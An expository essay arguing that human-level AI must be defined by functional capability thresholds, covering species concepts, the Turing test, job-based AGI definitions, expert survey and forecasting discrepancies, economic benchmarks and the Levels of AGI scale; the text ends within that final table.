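# Defining Human-Level AI by Function Instead of Species

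## Why belonging to a species does not fix a level of ability

Human-level artificial intelligence is, roughly, a machine that can do what people do about as well as people do it. Researchers have named it as a goal since the early decades of their field, but for most of that time the exact definition made little practical difference. It matters more now because forecasters predict when such a machine will arrive, AI companies test how close their systems are, and some contracts and safety rules impose duties that depend on whether a system qualifies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term for an AI system that can do a wide range of tasks, usually judged against human ability. It has no agreed definition either.

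All of these uses depend on a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that a system either has or has not reached. The word "human" names a species whose members biologists can identify, but membership does not fix a level of ability. The level has to come from a functional criterion, which is a test of what a system can do, regardless of what it is or what it is made of.

### Three things "human" can mean

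In "human-level", the word "human" can name a biological species, *Homo sapiens*. It can also describe a way of thinking, so that a human-like machine reasons, learns, errs and perhaps wants things as people do. Or it can serve as a reference for measurement, like "horse" in "horsepower", so that a human-level machine does certain tasks as well as certain people. A 100-horsepower engine need not resemble a horse. Engineers chose the unit's value, 550 foot-pounds per second, without deriving it from what makes an animal a horse.

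Writers on AI shift between defining the field's goal by how a machine works and defining it by what the machine can do. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) collect examples of both in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* Allen Newell and Herbert Simon subtitled their 1961 report on an early problem-solving program "a program that simulates human thought", which is a claim about how the program works. Nils Nilsson's 2006 goal was machines that can do every job people are paid to do, which a machine could meet even if it worked nothing like a human. Dietrich and colleagues complain that people often define human intelligence only as whatever most humans have. They also ask how much of human psychology, such as motivation, belongs in the definition, and find that few researchers address the question.

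A system can perform a task well without resembling a human mind. AlphaFold successfully predicts the shapes of proteins, a hard scientific task, yet Dietrich and colleagues expect to learn nothing of interest about human cognition from systems of its type. So when one person says a system is not human-level because it has no desires, and another says it is human-level because it outscores lawyers on an exam, they may not disagree about any fact, because one is judging the system's likeness to humans and the other its performance.

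### Species as lineages

If all humans shared some special set of properties, the species could supply a threshold, and a machine would reach human level by acquiring the set. *A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery, 2008) calls this the essentialist notion of human nature, in which the properties are separately necessary and jointly sufficient for being human. Philosophers and scientists have proposed language, reason, morality, humour and the knowledge of death. Descartes came close to setting such a threshold in 1637, in a passage that Machery quotes. He thought a machine might utter words but could not arrange them to answer meaningfully whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". His test would be open conversation, with the machine compared to the least able speaker he could think of.

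The essentialist notion fits badly with evolutionary biology. In *A Matter of Individuality*, first printed in 1978, the philosopher David Hull (2022) argued that species are historical entities with a place in space and time, a view shared by the biologist Michael Ghiselin. An organism belongs to its species by descent, much as a person belongs to a family, and its features are only evidence of where it belongs. In "On Human Nature" (1986), Hull used this view to argue against a human essence, and Ghiselin concluded that human nature is a superstition. As Machery reports Hull's argument, members of a species vary, partly because the conditions in which they develop vary. Sometimes every member of a species, and no other organism, may have some trait, but Hull called such situations "temporary, contingent and relatively rare", and an organism could lack the trait and still be a member.

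In *Historical Biological Essentialism*, Devitt (2018) describes the historical view as the consensus in the philosophy of biology. He partly disagrees because he thinks intrinsic properties, largely genetic ones, also help make an organism a member of its species. His disagreement changes little for thresholds, since a newborn has a complete human genome but cannot add two and two.

A newborn and an adult who has lost the power of speech through a stroke are both full members of *Homo sapiens*, so "as able as a member of the species" does not specify a level of ability. If matching any one member is enough, a machine that cannot do arithmetic reaches human level at it, because it does as well as the newborn. If a machine has to match every member, it must equal the best performer alive at each task, and the biological definition of the species does not help anyone find out who that is or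 how good they are. If the machine has to be a member itself, no machine will ever qualify, however able, because none descends from human parents.

Rival accounts of species and of human nature keep more of the old idea. The philosopher Richard Boyd treated a species as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of mechanisms such as interbreeding and shared development. No single property is necessary, so the stroke patient still counts as human. Hull had already objected to looser statistical versions because organisms can be sorted into species in indefinitely many ways if one looks only at which traits vary together. Boyd's mechanisms narrow the choice, but even if they narrow it enough, the cluster includes upright gait alongside memory and speech, and it does not specify how much of each trait a member has. Anyone who wanted a threshold would have to choose the abilities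 that matter and set a level for each, and Boyd's theory helps with neither.

Machery's own proposal comes closer to setting a level of ability. He defines human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species, and compares describing it to writing an entry in a field guide to birds. The description would include walking on two legs and the capacity to speak. These traits don't define membership in the species. Other species may share them, and some people lack them, though there is nothing wrong with lacking them. Because the account describes most humans, it could give someone setting a threshold for human-level AI a first list of tasks and a reason to look at ordinary people instead of champions.

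Machery's account of human nature is little help in setting a level of ability, because it leaves out most of what people learn. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but people learn this from experience, so Machery does not count the belief as part of human nature. The same reasoning excludes reading, long division and contract law, which are the kinds of abilities that forecasts and contracts tend to be about. Even for traits the account includes, "most humans can speak" does not specify how well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* reports that philosophers still dispute whether the expression "human nature" refers to anything at all, but a person can write a threshold without settling that dispute.

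### The ladder from mouse to human

Another way to define a level biologically is to rank whole species, with "human-level" a rung above "mouse-level" and "cat-level". Marino's (2024) encyclopedia entry traces this idea to Aristotle's *scala naturae*, which ranked stones, plants, "lower" animals and human beings in ascending order of worth as well as complexity. The idea persisted after Darwin as the phylogenetic scale. In 1958 the psychologist Harry Harlow still proposed that learning problems could be ordered by difficulty and that animals' success on them would roughly match their positions on the scale.

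In "Scala Naturae: Why there is no theory in comparative psychology" (1969), William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized the habit of ranking species on a single scale. Their main objection, which Dewey (2007) gives in textbook form, is that living species sit at the tips of separate branches of the evolutionary tree, and each has gone on evolving independently for millions of years. Cats did not descend from rats, monkeys from cats, or humans from chimpanzees, so there is no reason to expect their mental abilities to form a smooth progression. Marino adds that the differences between species run in all directions. Dolphins, for example, find their way by echoes, a sense that people lack.

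Under this objection, a psychologist can still give one test to four species and rank them by score, but can no longer expect the same order on the next test. Without that expectation, the species names label the scores but add no information. The comparative psychologist Greenberg replied to Hodos and Campbell that evolution does show improvement, with complexity as a possible indicator, and defended a modified ladder of "integrative levels". He may be right about animals, but an AI system has no place on the evolutionary tree, so somebody would still have to say which performances would put it on which level.

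People in AI who use the ladder seldom mean it as a literal ranking of species. Its best-known user is Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and for years a senior researcher at Meta. In a post reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he wrote that AI would have to reach "Cat-Level & Dog-Level" before human level. He explained the comparison to the Wall Street Journal in October 2024. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he said that cats have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, and that the AI systems of the day had none of these. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added that merely scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

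Read this way, "cat-level" is shorthand for four functions and a forecast that engineers will have to build them before the rest. Hodos and Campbell's objection does not apply to that forecast, whether or not it is true. But the shorthand does not specify what counts as having each function. A chatbot that keeps notes about its user from week to week has persistent memory under one definition and lacks it under another, and no fact about cats determines which definition to use. LeCun also grants that language models have linguistic abilities, which cats lack, so a system can be above the cat in one respect and below it in another, which a single ranking cannot show.

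### Judging by function

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing faced a similar confusion over the word "think". He remarked that if ordinary usage defined the word, the question of whether machines can think would have to be answered by a Gallup poll. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before.

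In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator communicates by typed text, which separates intellectual from physical capacities, so a machine loses nothing by having no skin. The interrogator can ask about almost any field, and Turing's sample questions include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The machine has to match the interrogator's error rate when people play the same game, which can be measured without a theory of what a human being is.

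One oddity of the game is that it rewards likeness as well as ability. In Turing's specimen exchange the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. A machine that gave the right sum at once would be better at arithmetic and worse at the game. Turing saw the difficulty. He granted that machines might do something which deserves the name of thinking but differs greatly from what a man does, and answered that the objection need trouble no one if a machine could in fact play well. On this account a pass counts for something and a failure shows little. (Whether even a pass shows intelligence is a separate and long-running argument.)

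Turing also gave a reason to disregard the machine's material. Charles Babbage planned his nineteenth-century Analytical Engine as an entirely mechanical computer, so the use of electricity in both modern computers and nerves is only a superficial similarity. Turing advised looking instead for "mathematical analogies of function". He gave the example of a wheel that clicks through three positions, one each second, unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of the positions. A small table describes the device completely by listing the wheel's next position for each combination of wheel and lever positions, and the lamp's state for each wheel position. Both a brass wheel and a program on a digital computer can follow this table.

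In *The nature of mental states*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) applied the idea to minds, arguing against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. A defender of that theory must specify one such state that occurs in every creature in pain, including mammals, reptiles, molluscs such as octopuses, and any extraterrestrial that can suffer. The same state must be physically impossible in any creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist, since evolution produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers every psychological state, so a single counterexample would refute it, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger has different physical correlates in octopuses and mammals.

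He proposed instead that pain is a functional state. His model is Turing's table with probabilities added. For every combination of an internal state and a set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and of each movement the creature may make. A state is whatever fills a certain place in the table. Thirst shows why this is plausible across species, because nobody would call an animal thirsty unless its behaviour tended towards drinking and changed once it had drunk. Philosophers call the general doctrine functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the view that a mental state is what it is because of its role in a cognitive system, whatever its internal constitution. The accompanying claim that one function can occur in different materials is called multiple realisability.

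A capability threshold needs only a narrow point from Putnam's theory, that a description of what a thing does need not mention neurons. His functional states concern a creature's internal organisation, but two systems organised differently may earn the same score on a test. Someone can therefore reject functionalism about pain, and deny that any computer has a mind, and still accept a functional criterion for translating contracts or diagnosing pneumonia.

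### The five choices in every functional threshold

To turn a functional criterion into a threshold, somebody has to make five choices.

The tasks are what the system has to do. The reference group is the people the system is compared with, and their measured performance on the same tasks is the human baseline. The measure turns performance into a number, such as the share of correct answers, the time a job takes or how often judges prefer the result. The cut-off is the score, percentile or success rate needed to reach the threshold. The test conditions are the time, tools, instructions, number of attempts and outside help that each side gets. Making these conditions fair is a separate problem because people and programs are so different.

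Turing made most of these choices in designing his game. The task is typed conversation on any subject, the measure is how often the interrogator decides wrongly, and the cut-off is how often that happens when a man plays. Requiring players to type also fixes part of the test conditions. The reference group is vaguer, because his description of the game doesn't specify which men and women should play or how skilled they should be at deceiving.

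The everyday claim "this program translates as well as a human" leaves all five open. Suppose a travel company and a hospital each test the same Spanish-to-English translation program on the same day. The program and all the figures are invented.

| Choice | The travel company's test | The hospital's test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 single sentences from menus, signs and messages | 500 consent forms of two pages each |
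| Reference group | Bilingual adults with no training in translation | Certified medical translators |
| Measure | Share of sentences on which judges, not knowing which is which, rate the program's version at least as good as the person's | Share of forms with no error that could change a patient's decision |
| Cut-off | 50% | The translators' own share |
| Test conditions | One minute a sentence, no dictionary | Two hours a form; the translators have glossaries and a colleague who checks their work |
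| Result | 310 of 500, or 62% | Program 440 of 500, or 88%; translators 480 of 500, or 96% |
| Verdict | As good as a human | Not as good as a human |

Both tests are reasonable, and the program is the same in both. Fewer than these five changes could also reverse the verdict. If the hospital's test compared the program with untrained bilingual adults instead, and they produced 400 sound forms, or 80%, the program would pass. If the test kept the certified translators but took away their glossaries and the colleague, and they fell to 430 forms, or 86%, the program would pass by two percentage points without having improved.

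Once someone has fixed the five choices, whether a program is "human-level" is a matter of fact and not up to the speaker: 440 is fewer than 480. Classification in biology is similar. Constantine Sandis, writing in the same encyclopedia as Marino, describes the philosopher John Dupré's "promiscuous realism", the view that the differences between groups of animals are real but there is more than one correct way to classify animals by them. Sandis also gives the example of the tomato, which botanists call a fruit but which the United States Supreme Court ruled a vegetable in 1893, making it subject to import taxes. Some choices are also wrong for a given purpose. A hospital would be making a mistake if it relied on the travel company's result, because how well a program handles menus is poor evidence of how well it will handle a consent form.

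## Thresholds defined by human work, and how their wording moves forecasts

The travel company and the hospital had to invent their translation tests. A definition based on jobs has more to start from, because an occupation already has tasks, people who do them, a going wage and customers who object to bad results. Whoever writes the definition still has to decide which workers count and how many of the tasks are enough. Small differences in wording can change forecasts a great deal. In one large survey, questions about "every task" and about every occupation produced expected dates 69 years apart.

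### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, argued in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005) that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. He proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test. His lecture slides list both tests under the question of how anyone would know that a computer is intelligent, then give sample occupations, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

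Unlike Turing's typed conversation, which deliberately left out the body, the employment test includes physical jobs such as cleaning a room. It also doesn't reward imitating people, since a machine that examines accounts has no reason to add slowly or make human mistakes. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably, so the test gives a scale as well as a pass-or-fail result.

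*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares Nilsson's employment test with two others. In the coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the "robot college student test", which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. MIRI considers the employment test more demanding than the college test, which is reasonable, since a graduate has shown competence in one subject and the employment test covers the whole labour market.

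A thousand separate programs, each built for one job, could in principle automate most paid tasks without any of them being general. Nilsson preferred general systems that people could teach new jobs. The difference may not matter for forecasting employment, but it matters for deciding whether a general intelligence exists, so the test conditions have to specify whether one system must do all the jobs.

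### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has had practical consequences because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft attached terms to AGI. The definition is very incomplete as a capability threshold. It gives a field of tasks, a loose cut-off ("most") and one test condition (high autonomy), but not which humans to compare the systems with or how to measure the result.

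"Most" could refer to occupations, workers or wages. In an invented economy of 100 workers, a machine outperforms the office workers and the specialists but not the carers.

| Occupation | Workers | Wage | Total wages | Does the machine outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 60 | $20,000 | $1.2 million | No |
| Office workers | 30 | $60,000 | $1.8 million | Yes |
| Specialists | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | Yes |

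The machine covers two of the three occupations and 73% of the wages, but only 40% of the workers. It is therefore AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to workers. "Economically valuable" also leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. What the term covers can also shift over time, because once a machine does a task for almost nothing, people stop paying much for it and its share of the economy shrinks. A definition could avoid this shift by using the jobs and wages of a specified year.

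Paraphrases also change the threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes the Charter's standard as performance "at or above human level", but the Charter requires a machine to outperform people. A machine that equals people would therefore meet the paraphrased standard but not the original.

### Every task, or every occupation

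The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which used two definitions of machines that outperform people in every area.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do every task better than human workers and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour exists once people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Under both definitions, respondents should ignore aspects of the work where being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a juror. Both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts even if nobody chooses to use it.

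The table sets out the five choices for each definition.

| Definition | Tasks | Reference group | Measure | Cut-off | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Jobs people do for pay | Unstated | Share of jobs machines do acceptably | "Most" paid tasks | Ideally one general system that people can teach |
| OpenAI Charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Unstated | Better than humans at "most" of the work | Highly autonomous |
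| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Quality and cost | Better and cheaper at all of them | Unaided; feasible, even if unused |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | Quality and cost | Better and cheaper at all of them | Unaided; feasible, even if unused |

HLMI and full automation of labour differ only in that HLMI is defined by tasks and full automation by occupations. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. On a strict reading, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI.

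### Sixty-nine years apart

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six AI venues in the previous year answered the survey. Respondents saw different subsets of the questions, and 1,714 gave dates for HLMI while 774 did for full automation. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities.

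Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the resulting curves. If F_i(t) is respondent i's fitted probability that the milestone is reached by year t, the combined forecast is F(t) = (1/n) Σ F_i(t), and the headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 0.5. That year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

Earlier rounds had produced similar gaps. In the 2016 survey, the 50% dates were 2061 for HLMI and 2136 for full automation. In the 2022 survey, they were 2060 and 2164. The HLMI date moved one year earlier while the full automation date moved 28 years later, which is odd if the two phrases describe nearly the same event.

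Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Before estimating when full automation would happen, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated and estimate a date for it too.

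The assumption about disruption probably explains little of the gap. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers to the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among people asked for probabilities by fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, and the median chance of full automation was 2%. Suppose a researcher held both views, and they differed only because a disaster might stop science. The chance of avoiding disaster could then be at most 2/30, or about 7%, and few people can have thought that a catastrophe by 2043 was at least 93% likely.

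The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Respondents had just pictured the hardest job to automate when they were asked about full automation. Those asked about "every task" may have pictured ordinary tasks and overlooked the hard ones. People may also think of a job as more than its listed tasks, because someone has to notice what needs doing and take responsibility for it. Both explanations are guesses, but an experiment could test the first by asking the same warm-up questions before the HLMI question.

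The gap also appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting did not create it. Among respondents asked for dates at fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. But averaging affects what the date 2116 means. For both 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who thought full automation almost impossible by then and another who thought it almost certain. If one person gives 1% and another gives 95%, the average is 48%, although neither thinks the chance is close to even. In his rerun of the original method, the chance of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

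The format of the question also changes forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away when respondents filled in years and 34 years away when they filled in probabilities. Adamczewski notes that a purist might therefore call expert opinion on the subject unstable or undefined.

He prefers to pool the task and occupation answers with equal weight. His curve, which also uses medians and more flexible fitting, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Part of his reason is how people cite the survey. Of the 20 citing articles he looked at, seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. Pooling would make it harder to pick the more convenient date. But it is only appropriate if the two questions are about the same event. If respondents understood them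 differently, the pooled dates don't correspond to either threshold in the survey.

Later summaries have blurred the definitions further. The review by Sarma and colleagues, which language models largely drafted under human direction, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's instructions were to disregard adoption. It also defines HLMI as Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did in an earlier survey, as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That standard is much easier to meet than one that requires machines to beat workers on quality and cost at every task.

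AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the 50% date had moved to 2042 for HLMI and to 2098 for full automation. The gap between them had narrowed to 56 years, and the authors still could not explain it. They had invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580. They thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws names from.

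The newer dates should carry more weight than those of 2023, but the answers behind them were already more than 18 months old when published. Comparisons between rounds also have to allow for a change in who took part. *FAQ*, Grace's account of the survey's methods, lists the expansion from two venues to six in 2023 among the biggest changes. Her team checked for differences in that round and found that respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

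### Questions that have to resolve

A question on a forecasting site needs rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Metaculus, which combines predictions from its users, has three questions that people often cite as forecasts of human-level AI, and none of them uses a list of jobs.

The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. The "first general AI system" question is harder. Its Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also answer exam questions across many subjects, solve job-interview programming problems and control a robot that assembles a model car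 from instructions.

The third question is whether machines will reach parity with people by 2040. To qualify, a machine must outscore at least two of three graduate students on a two-hour exam set by expert interviewers. The students come from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. A commenter on the forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, who has a physics degree from such a university, doubted they would pass. Because the question asks for a probability by a fixed year, it has no median date to compare with the others.

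On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The two questions had similar numbers of forecasters (about 1,800 and 1,900) on the same site and day, so the four-year difference probably comes mostly from the definitions. Forecasts have changed much more over time. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They also suspect that checkable rules make such forecasts earlier, because checkable targets have to be narrow and narrow targets are easier to reach.

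*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The institute's AGI threshold is again based on occupations, and requires a system to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical one. This specifies which people a system must beat, which the Charter leaves open. The forecast is unusual, however, because it concerns whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists.

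In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the institute reported a median probability of 80% that this agreement will come before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. These years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so someone who gives that an 80% chance and 2050 as the median year is giving AGI only a 40% chance by 2050.

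| Threshold | Who answered | Date of reading | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users | July 2026 | October 2032 |
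| Better than the 90th-percentile professional | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional | Superforecasters | Published June 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |

Experts and superforecasters answered about the same threshold, so their three-year difference reflects opinion. Metaculus's date of 2032 and the expert panel's date of 2050 differ in both definition and opinion, so not all of the 18-year gap should be read as disagreement about the pace of AI. The two thresholds can't be ranked by difficulty, because the Metaculus question requires robotics, while the panel's excludes physical work but covers every other occupation.

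People still often disagree when they answer the same question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic. 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. This second comparison is harder to interpret, because "my own work" means different tasks for Anthropic's staff than for a typical US worker.

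### Defining the threshold by its effects

Another approach defines the threshold by AI's effect on the world instead of by comparison with people. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often translate this into a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. An economy growing 30% a year instead of 3% would double in under three years instead of about 23.

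This threshold has no reference group or human baseline, and a system with uneven abilities can meet it. A machine that was very bad at cooking and comedy could still transform the economy by automating research. Karnofsky later described such a system under the name PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". However, nobody can test for an industrial revolution before it happens, so a government that wanted to prepare for one would need an earlier sign based on ability. The threshold also excludes a very able system that its owners keep locked away.

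In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra used biology to forecast when transformative AI might arrive, not to define it. She started from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs each second and used them to guess how large a capable neural network would have to be. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train that network, in some versions basing the amount on the computation in a human childhood or in the whole of evolution. Finally, she projected when falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets would make the training affordable. Sarma and colleagues put her median at around 2050.

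The brain figures help estimate what it would take to reach the threshold, but they do not define it. A program that transformed the economy would count as transformative even if it used a hundredth of a brain's processing power, and matching that power would not be enough if the computer did nothing useful. People who reject every comparison between brains and computers can therefore still accept Cotra's target, though they would need another way to estimate when it will be reached. The forecast can also change while the target stays the same. By 2022 Cotra's median was 2040, and according to Sarma and colleagues, rerunning such models with newer data gives estimates centred on about 2030.

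### Grading machines on paid work

Surveys record what people expect. Researchers have also begun to hand AI systems samples of paid work and grade the results.

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and completed the tasks themselves. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's version with the human's without knowing which was which. The best system at release, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in just under 48% of comparisons.

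A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as game development, architecture and animation. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

GPT-5 scored about 39% on GDPval and under 2% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests used human judges to compare its work with that of experienced workers, so the gap probably comes mainly from the tasks. GDPval's tasks took a professional about seven hours on average and came with clear instructions and files. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects averaged nearly 29 hours and often required several kinds of file that worked together. These scores date from autumn 2025, and AI companies have since replaced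 the systems tested, but the gap shows that quoting either figure as the share of human work AI could do would be misleading.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested a broader set of tasks with a lower cut-off. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect leading models to succeed at most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

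Those percentages refer to work of "minimally sufficient quality", which may be well below what a good professional would produce. The researchers also restricted the set to tasks that a language model could attempt. A success rate of 70% on those tasks does not mean that AI can do 70% of anyone's job, still less the parts of a job that involve lifting things or meeting people. (Their use of working time to describe tasks resembles the time-horizon measure, which grades difficulty by how long a skilled person takes.)

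### Ability and replacement

Critics of work-based thresholds object that employers do not replace people just because a machine can do the job. The machine may cost too much, the law may require a licensed human, or customers may prefer a person. In those cases, a low rate of replacement does not necessarily mean that AI is unable to do the work.

The survey definitions deal with part of this. "Think feasibility, not adoption" excludes delays caused by regulation and slow employers, and the juror clause excludes work for which being human is itself a qualification. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) gives a reason for such exceptions. If a few customers insist on human waiters, machines can never take over the job entirely, but that would make little difference to other questions about AI.

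Price is harder to set aside because HLMI and full automation of labour both include it. Suppose a machine reviews contracts as well as a lawyer who charges $50 per review. If the machine costs $60 per review, it fails the price condition. It would pass if a fall in electricity prices cut its cost to $40, or if the lawyer's fee rose to $70, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Whether a machine meets a threshold that includes price therefore depends partly on electricity prices and lawyers' fees.

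Whether this is a fault depends on the definition's purpose. AI Impacts distinguishes human-level ability "at any cost" from human-level ability at human cost. The first matters to someone worried about what a dangerous system could do, since a government might pay a million dollars for an attack that a person could carry out for a thousand, while the second matters to someone forecasting wages. A definition can serve both readers if it reports quality and cost separately.

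Quality raises a similar problem. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If the definition requires equal quality, a whole occupation can disappear without AI reaching human level at it. But if the definition accepts any quality that customers will buy, many ordinary machines already qualify, since people have long preferred cheap factory goods to handmade ones. Whether machines have replaced workers is therefore not enough to show whether they match human ability.

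OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* takes the objection further, arguing that new technology often changes the whole process instead of copying what a worker did, so measuring human-level ability may be irrelevant to predicting how far AI will replace people. This is a strong objection to using HLMI to forecast unemployment. A warehouse that puts a radio tag on every box no longer needs people to read shelf labels, even if no machine can read them. The objection is weaker against HLMI as a measure of ability, because a machine still either can or cannot read a label, and that matters wherever boxes have no tags.

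Forecasters can give one date for when AI will be able to do the work and another for when it will actually do it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, an undated blog post, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. It calls the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives even odds that this gap will be shorter than ten years. Evidence from earlier technologies suggests that such gaps can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after firms began to adopt it. They also note that software spreads faster, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months of launch. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045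 could therefore both be right.

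## Thresholds defined by a profile of cognitive abilities

Jobs combine many abilities, so a machine's failure at bookkeeping does not by itself show whether it cannot add, cannot read receipts or has forgotten what the client asked for last week. Some researchers therefore define human-level AI by a cognitive profile, a set of scores from separate tests of abilities such as memory, reasoning and learning. To turn a profile into a threshold, they have to choose which abilities to include and how to treat uneven scores, and both choices can change whether a machine counts as human-level.

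### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI", a scale that rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A narrow system handles one task or a clearly limited set, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

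| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
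| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

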